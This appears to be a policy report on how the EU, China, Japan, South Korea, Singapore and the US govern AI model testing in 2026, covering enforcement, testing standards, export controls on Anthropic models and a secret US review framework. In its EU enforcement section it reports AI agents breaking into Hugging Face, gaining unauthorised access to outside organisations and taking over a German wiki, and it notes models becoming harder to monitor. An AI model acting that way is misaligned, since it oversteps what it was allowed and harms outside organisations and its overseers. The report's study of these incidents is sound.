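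Now suppose each company gave its model only one attempt at each hacking task, and both models turn out to be much better at hacking than the companies reported. The AI Office can demand their records and then evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) explains that the office can ask for access to source code as well as to the model. If the problem is serious, the Commission can require stronger safeguards, restrict a model's sale or order a recall.

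Before that point, either company can offer to fix the problem. The Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This is a second way for a voluntary promise to become an obligation under the Act, and it is also open to companies that have not signed the code.

The Commission could fine the companies up to 3% of their turnover, which is €60 million for each. Signing the code does not protect Alder, because a single attempt was probably not the thorough testing it had promised. But breaking the code is not an offence in itself, so the Commission would have to show that Alder breached the Act, as it would for Birch. Unlike Birch, Alder could point to commitments it had kept. Both companies could challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

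For a much smaller provider with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the Act's alternative maximum fine of €15 million would apply. Such a company has more reason to value the certainty the code offers, but it may find the testing harder to afford.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the full code:

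- **American companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias

Elon Musk's company xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the code's copyright provisions as overreach. It must therefore show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

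Meta has refused to sign any part of the code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developers whose open-weight models CAISI has tested, are not listed as signatories either. If they put models that pose systemic risk on the EU market, the Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply.

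Signing the code has not guaranteed close cooperation with the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it. In spring 2026, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while the Commission was still seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

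### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained those powers on 2 August 2026, but planned to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which AI Office staff discuss a provider's testing and safeguards with the provider. It called these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and intended to use its formal powers when they were not enough.

The AI Office started using its enforcement powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler notes that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in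 the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

That number is larger than the current list of signatories, so at least some of the companies had probably not signed. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had chosen not to write to some providers because it had recently been in close contact with them.

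In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An Anthropic model separately gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

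By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case against any provider or imposed a fine under these rules by then.

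Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

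That wording helps OpenAI but does not settle the matter. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if their duties began only at release. A second OpenAI model was also involved, and if it was on the market, the company had duties for it. If the Act does not cover unreleased models, the code's commitments on testing during development go further than the law, and any signatory could drop them by withdrawing its signature.

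Incident reporting has a similar gap. OpenAI filed a report with the EU about another case, in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web points out that no reporting deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in a way nobody intended but causes no measurable harm.

### Does the code go too far, or not far enough?

Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) observed in *The European Union's AI code of practice* that the code was at the centre of "heated discussions" even before the duties began. Meta's complaint that the code exceeds the Act has some basis in the text. The Act's requirements for technical documentation mention "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, which suggests that a provider may choose, whereas the code normally requires both internal and external evaluators. The code also includes risk tiers and six-monthly updates, which the Act does not mention.

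Defenders of the code reply that the Act demands "state of the art" evaluation, so somebody has to spell out what that means, and that a company that finds the code excessive can prove its compliance in another way. This argument is good in law but weaker in practice, because the Commission suggests that companies outside the code compare their methods with it. Birch can leave out the external evaluators, but it will probably have to explain why.

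Other critics think the companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, objected in 2025 that model providers had attended dedicated workshops with the experts while civil society groups had fewer chances to take part. The Act itself gives providers a more direct role. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite all providers to help draw up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process".

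These critics disliked some of the changes between drafts. An early draft required providers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the final version does not include it among the four compulsory risks. Providers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but they have more freedom to conclude that these are not systemic. Organisations representing authors, musicians and publishers also found the copyright chapter too weak.

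Companies did not necessarily get what they wanted. The final code kept the requirements that would burden developers most: outside evaluation, reports to the regulator and a commitment not to go ahead while risks are unacceptable. Some changes may also reflect the limits of the science, because evaluators have better-developed tests for hacking than for a model's effects on society. Company influence is easier to see in the choice of which risks developers must assess and in their freedom to set their own risk tiers.

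Another objection is that, however strict the text is, providers write most of the evidence the AI Office uses to judge them. In November, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims, including how much computing power they used and what their evaluations found.

That would require more staff. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The Digital Omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the office but does not specify an amount.

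The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, which would mean a first review by July 2027. It could use the review to set common risk tiers or clarify the rules on unreleased models. Signatories would then have to decide whether to sign the new version, so the AI Office would risk losing some of them if it made the code much stricter.

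## How do China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore combine guidelines with law?

Official testing guidance has the most force in China, where companies use it to complete a compulsory filing for public chatbots. South Korea also has binding rules but has put off most fines. Japan's AI law has no penalties, and Singapore has no general AI law.

### China: an advisory test for a compulsory filing

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and are binding. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This requirement covers most chatbots, but the article does not specify how to carry out the assessment.

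The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied the method in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. The document is neither a law nor a national standard, but it tells companies that file to assess their services by its method and submit the report. Regulators can use it as a reference for judging the result. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes it as setting a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. A company that ignored the document would still have to file and persuade officials to accept another test.

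TC260-003 recommends that a company planning to launch a chatbot write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of the risks concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the system or harming the country's image, and nine concern discrimination. Each of those 17 risks should have at least 50 questions. The other 14, which include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy and unreliable medical information, should have at least 20 each. These minimums total 1,130, so the company can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. It should update the questions every month.

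The company also writes 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It then runs these tests:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% free of the 31 risks |
| Answers to the main test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
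| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |

For the main test, the company must show that at least 90% of answers are free of prohibited content in each of three separate checks, done by people, by keyword search and by a classifier. A chatbot could therefore give 100 prohibited answers to 1,000 questions and still pass.

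The last test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything political. The questions the chatbot should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and it is allowed to refuse at most 15 of 300. The tests are meant both to censor chatbots and to make sure they can discuss sensitive subjects in an approved way.

TC260-003 lets companies run the tests themselves or hire someone else to do it. They can also use a different safety measure from the one specified if they prove that it works as well, but the report must record that they did not follow the provision. If the company does its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and its legal aspects must sign the report, which makes it harder to blame a junior employee for a false result.

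From May to July 2024, TC260 consulted on turning the document into a national standard. The resulting standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. A standards seller's page for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as "recommended", so it is still formally voluntary. However, according to the standard's introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation.

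The standard has a higher status than TC260-003, but some of the procedure is now less strict. The main text requires a 90% pass rate. The question banks, sample sizes and refusal percentages have moved to an appendix marked "for reference". The standard also extends the tests to every language and medium a service supports, and tells companies to check their models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave.

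Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped write both texts, alongside universities and state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. DeepSeek also helped draft the national standard. The companies therefore had a say in how hard the tests would be.

The tests focus on content and have little in common with CAISI's work on dangerous capabilities. TC260-003 tells companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no tests for these. An editorial note on the English translation of *Cybersecurity Technology* also questions whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models so often.

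### Japan: a law without penalties

Japan enacted its AI law in June 2025, mainly to encourage AI research and use. Under Article 7 of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. Under Article 13, the government is to establish guidelines that reflect international norms. The Act does not require anyone to test a model and contains no fines.

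Article 16 gives the government a milder power. Officials must analyse cases in which the misuse of AI has violated people's rights, and can then offer guidance and advice or take "other necessary measures". According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, these measures can include publicly naming a company that breaches its duties. The Act does not mention naming companies, although the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* lists "announcement" alongside guidance and advice. It is unclear whether a company that ignored a testing guide would breach its duty to cooperate.

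Japan has several layers of guidance. The government adopted general guidelines under the Act on 19 December 2025. Two ministries published version 1.2 of their AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March 2026 (Kitahama Partners, *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)*, 2026). The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up within its Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024, gives more detailed advice on testing.

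The institute's guide to evaluation lists ten subjects to assess: harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. For each, it describes a desirable state and suggests questions. For example, a robust system gives stable output when someone enters garbled text or tries to trick it. The guide sets no pass marks, so a Japanese developer and a Chinese one might run similar tests for discrimination, but only the Chinese developer would have an official score to reach.

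In July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute revised its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2026) to add two subjects: how AI agents behave on their own and how they interact with outside systems. The institute based the changes on more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 publications. One new question is whether an operator can observe and control risky actions, such as deleting files or gaining extra permissions. Under the guide, the managers who develop or provide a system should evaluate it repeatedly. The guide recommends outside evaluators to make the results more objective, but does not require them.

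The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) explains how an organisation can choose a team, plan and carry out attacks on a system's safeguards, and decide how to fix the weaknesses it finds. The 2025 version added detailed procedures and sample reports from a trial on a prototype system, to show companies what a finished exercise looks like.

In September 2025 the institute released free software that puts both guides into practice. A group that included NTT, Fujitsu, NEC and Microsoft tried it, and Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) describes several problems they reported. Without clear thresholds, staff lacked confidence in their decisions, which could delay the use of AI. Companies also found it hard to calculate the financial return on safety work.

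The group therefore wanted something closer to the fixed standards that businesses often oppose. It suggested separating minimum standards from recommended ones according to the risk. Experts the group interviewed also wanted test results to count as evidence that a company had taken reasonable care. If Japanese courts accepted this evidence, a voluntary guide could affect lawsuits without a change to the 2025 Act.

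The institute may also become more like its British counterpart. In December 2025 the prime minister called for it to have 200 staff; in March 2026 it had about 30. *JAI-Trust* (Akiko Murakami, 2026), a presentation by the institute's director, sets out plans for the institute to grow to about 60 staff, evaluate AI systems itself and help design a scheme for assessing whether they meet standards. It still favours voluntary measures but offers technical support for binding rules if the government needs them.

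### South Korea: binding duties with delayed fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four levels of rules: the Act, an enforcement decree, ministry notices and guidelines. The Act and the decree create the duties, and the guidelines explain how to fulfil them.

Two sets of duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act matter most for evaluation. Article 32 covers "high-performance" AI, and Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, recruitment and loans. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both. For example, a large model that helps a bank assess loan applications might do so.

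South Korea's threshold for high-performance AI is 10^26 computing operations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. That matches California's threshold and is ten times the EU's. A developer whose model used 4 × 10^25 operations would therefore have systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under Article 32 of South Korea's law.

Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor it for safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry published guidelines for these duties on the day the Act took effect. They explain which systems the duties cover, who is responsible and how to assess foreseeable risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*. They also include good practices for red teaming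 and handling incidents. Four other guidelines cover transparency, how to decide whether a system is high-impact, the duties of companies that offer high-impact systems, and impact assessments.

A developer that ignores the advice on red teaming does not automatically break the law. The ministry would have to conclude that the developer had failed in a duty under the Act, and could then order it to correct the problem. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists violating such an order and refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine. The maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) is tiny for a frontier developer, so the power to suspend a service is a more serious threat.

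South Korea is holding off on fines and most investigations for now. Before the Act took effect, the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised a grace period for fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The period lasts at least a year, so fines could begin in January 2027 at the earliest. According to the US government's International Trade Administration, the ministry will also generally put off investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

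Critics think the delay defeats the purpose of the law. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Supporters can reply that companies needed time to learn the rules, since the ministry published its safety guidelines only on the day the duties began. But companies have less reason to hurry if the ministry might extend the grace period.

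Public purchasing could provide a stronger incentive. In May 2026 the ministry proposed confirming AI products and services so that public buyers would give them priority consideration, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026). If the ministry made safety testing a condition for confirmation, its guidelines could affect companies far below the computing threshold.

### Singapore: free tools and trials with companies

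Singapore began with a testing tool instead of a law. In 2022 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital industry, launched AI Verify, a voluntary framework with free software. A company answers questions about how it applies 11 principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight, and supplies documents as evidence. The software then runs technical tests, such as comparing how often a model that screens loan applications wrongly rejects people from different groups.

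AI Verify produces a report but does not pass or fail the system. IMDA does not promise that a system assessed this way is free of risk or bias. In 2023 IMDA made the code public and set up the AI Verify Foundation, whose leading members included Google, IBM and Microsoft. It also worked with NIST to match AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so that companies can reuse evidence gathered for one when applying the other.

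The original software worked better for models that sort or predict, such as the loan model, than for chatbots. In 2024 the foundation added Project Moonshot, a free tool for running benchmarks and red teaming on language models. The Japan AI Safety Institute drew on Moonshot and Singapore's published list of evaluation methods when it wrote its own guide.

IMDA published a draft "starter kit" in May 2025 for testing applications built on language models. It covers four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data, and attacks in which a user's prompt overrides the application's instructions. Unlike most guidance for frontier developers, it focuses on applications. A hospital's chatbot might use an excellent model but give a patient the wrong dose because it found an outdated leaflet in the hospital's files. A benchmark of the model alone would miss that error.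 Testers need to check the whole application, and sometimes the search tool or content filter separately, to find the cause.

The kit drew on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a trial that matched 17 organisations using AI, including Changi General Hospital, with 16 specialist testing companies. The testers found that organisations often lacked suitable test data and had to create it, because general benchmarks did not match their uses. They also found language models useful for grading answers, provided that people checked the grades. The participants were volunteers already interested in testing, but other organisations would probably face the same practical difficulties.

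Regulators of particular industries can give this kind of guidance more weight. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks and insurers, proposed guidelines on managing the risks of AI. Breaking its guidelines is not an offence, but the authority can consider a breach when it judges how risky an institution is. A bank therefore has more reason than a shop to test a chatbot carefully, even if both use the same model.

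### What each government can do, and who takes part

Suppose a developer offers the same chatbot in all four countries and ignores the official advice on testing. Its position would be quite different in each:

| Country | Is there a legal duty to test or assess the chatbot? | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, if it could influence public opinion | Refuse the filing, order changes or suspend the service |
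| Japan | No, only a general duty to cooperate | Offer advice and perhaps publish the developer's name |
| South Korea | Yes, if it is above the computing threshold or is high-impact | Order changes or suspend the service, and later fine a developer that disobeys |
| Singapore | No general duty | Nothing for ignoring the advice itself, though other laws still apply |

Singapore's data protection commission can fine a large company up to 10% of its turnover in the country for breaking privacy law. If a company didn't test its chatbot and the chatbot leaked customers' records, the lack of testing could become part of the case against the company, even though no law required it to use the starter kit.

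China has an advantage in enforcement because it can control access to its market. Its authorities can also have foreign services blocked if they do not comply. But its filing rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, even though an agent could still cause harm there.

Figures on uptake are hard to compare. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed China's national filing, up from 64 a year earlier. Filing is compulsory, so this growth partly reflects the number of new services. The total also does not measure how many applicants failed or whether the services kept meeting the 90% rate after later updates.

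More than 30 organisations joined the Japan AI Safety Institute's working group on practical trials, according to the institute's *National Status Report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). About ten companies joined the separate group on its testing software. These figures measure interest more than use. Like Singapore's count of 17 pilot participants, they don't show how many developers follow the guides when they release a product.

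South Korea does not appear to have published figures on how many developers follow its safety guidelines. The ministry could publish them before the grace period ends, because developers above the threshold already have to report their safety measures to it.

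## Can voluntary testing become compulsory without a new law?

Unlike China and South Korea, the United States has no national law that requires developers to assess their models. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, ten days after President Trump told officials to design a voluntary review. Critics on the left and the right now describe the review as a de facto licensing system, while the White House says developers may decline to take part.

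### Section 3 of the executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. According to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, the administration had pulled an earlier version of the order when technology leaders were already at the White House for the signing. Mondaq notes that officials considered a 90-day review before settling on 30 days.

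Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. They must consult NIST, but the section does not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with five developers.

Section 3(a) of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but it is unclear whether the director sets the threshold, rules on each model, or does both. Officials can share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its result without seeing the test. The threshold concerns only hacking,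 so a model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was poor at cyberattacks would not meet it.

Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

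The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If the government used all 30 days and only the partners had the model for the next two weeks, the public would wait 44 days. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. The added delay could be much shorter than 44 days if the developer used the same weeks for its own final tests.

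The system is called voluntary because section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5(a) of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so an agency that has a separate power to restrict a model can still use that power.

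A developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer either, because section 5(c) provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models. Under its terms, the company needed a licence before it could export either model or give any foreign national access, including foreign employees working in the United States. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit, alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

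The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Wilful breaches of export controls are crimes, so it had a strong reason not to wait for a court.

Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Another American company had reportedly told the government that researchers could use one to make the models find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes something much less serious. Anthropic understood that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models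 could also find.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth. Fable had undergone government testing, though. American officials, UK AISI and private testers had attacked its safeguards before its launch, and Anthropic put the total effort, including its own, at thousands of hours. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

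The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence for a particular export because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. The department can send one confidentially to a single company, without first proposing a rule and taking comments.

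Lawyers quickly questioned both grounds. The main question is whether using a chatbot over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked this power.

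The government could reply that access to a model can reveal its technology. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers train their own models on its models' answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the reply would succeed. Programmers can reconstruct source code, the readable form of a program, from object code, the form a computer runs. Yet the rules on giving technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make object code a controlled technology, the possibility of distillation may not make a chatbot's answers one.

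The regulation on military intelligence also seems a poor fit for a letter that covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence worldwide.

On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that the company's efforts had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5, the model the public had been using, stayed off. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

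In return, Anthropic had to make commitments, which Lutnick listed in a letter reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The company agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

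Anthropic's cooperation on future models was therefore no longer purely voluntary. No statute required it, but the company had promised it in exchange for the end of a binding restriction, which the department could restore if the company broke that promise.

### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June, the day the government partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to all its customers, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman introduced the change with the words "Bad news" and said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and expected it to be the best route to a wider release within weeks.

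Axios reported on 8 July, 12 days later, that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

OpenAI's statements show that the government made a request and that the company changed its plans as a result, but not that anyone threatened the company. Protect Democracy alleges "on information and belief" that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government to limit distribution. That legal phrase means a party believes something but has not yet proved it.

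The request also came before the voluntary framework existed. OpenAI said it was working with the administration to develop the framework and a "repeatable process" for later models. So the government was already influencing releases five weeks before it finished the procedure for doing so.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said the framework was complete. According to Protect Democracy, the official told reporters that although the framework was unclassified, the government would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. The next day officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. Nolan reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement, although only a handful were present when officials discussed the framework.

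Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meeting or heard about it. Their accounts go further than the order's published text:

| | What official documents show | What journalists have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the review covers | Models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models that are "state of the art" and pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
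| Open-weight models | The order does not mention them | Exempt for now |
| When a developer hands over its model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | When the model is as close as possible to ready for launch |
| Who does the review | Several agencies share responsibility, and the NSA's director decides what counts as covered | An assortment of officials from across the administration |
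| Conditions during the review | Protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property | A high-security environment, detailed logs of access, and limits on employees' access |

The reported limits on employees may be the most important of these details. Nolan reads them as applying to the developer's own staff, who could not use their new model freely while the government tested it. Companies often use a model internally long before they sell it, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July involved an unreleased model. If the report is right, the framework covers a risk from internal use that many rules miss, but it also makes a review more burdensome, because the developer loses the use of the model as well as sales.

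The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to include these models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Some people in the industry think the exemption helps companies that are trying to catch up by removing an obstacle. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exemption keeps the Chinese models that worry Washington most out of the review, but their developers would be unlikely to volunteer anyway, and CAISI can test the models once the weights are public.

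### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on threats to democratic institutions, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In mid-September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority for the review, and the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same executive order created.

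On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, claiming that the law exempted all 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

The government had to describe the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government pointed to only one record on the review's legal authority, a draft executive order from 24 May that includes a discussion of agencies' authorities.

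The other 28 records are messages to AI developers dated 25 June to 17 September. They name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it took these names from confidential customer lists companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office.

These 28 messages are the best official evidence of how the system works in practice. They show that officials were clearing specific organisations for access before the framework was complete, and continued to do so for at least six weeks afterwards. Officials were therefore not only testing models but also helping to decide which customers could use one first. The descriptions of the messages do not show whether officials ever rejected a customer that a developer had proposed, or what happened to a developer that disagreed.

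The government cites national security as its main reason for withholding the framework. This exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified, but the official reportedly said in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the document later, as its rules sometimes allow. The government also relies on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information and on the privacy of advice to the president. It says it is withholding the partners' names partly because they are confidential business information.

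No court appears to have ruled on these claims as of early December. A judge can read the seven pages in private before deciding whether the public may see any of them.

### Is this licensing?

In a licensing system, the law forbids an activity unless an authority permits it. The review is not a licensing system by that definition, because no law forbids developers from releasing a model that the government has not seen.

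In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government now determines the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and Conner regards the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer.

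Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute reached a conclusion similar to that of the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He called the system a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy, which Trump had repealed. Thierer objects to the burden on companies and to rules made in private, whereas Conner worries that an administration acting in secret could favour its friends or demand political changes to a model's answers. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate, but he wants Congress to set the conditions.

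The administration can point to the text of the order, which disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement. According to King & Spalding, the White House also said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". On this view, officials offer developers a test and some help choosing partners, and have no approval to give or refuse. Developers have their own reasons to accept. If banks and hospitals can use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in their systems before criminals get access to it, the developer is less likely to be blamed for an attack.

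The events of June fit neither account perfectly. If the government had no say over releases, Altman would not have needed to work with it "to get to general availability", and Lutnick would not have attached conditions to Fable's return. But the export controls did not punish Anthropic for staying out of the review. They followed a reported jailbreak, and the framework did not yet exist. Anthropic had let American officials test Fable's safeguards, and there is no public record of it refusing a request. No developer is publicly known to have declined the finished framework and suffered for it, but the participants' names are secret, so such a case could easily go unnoticed.

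The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Conner's. Twice in 2026, the government controlled when a leading American developer could offer a model to the public, once by legal order and once by request. These cases show that the government can stop or delay releases. Nobody outside the process can tell whether every covered model now needs permission, because the document that would show this is secret.

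### The case for secrecy

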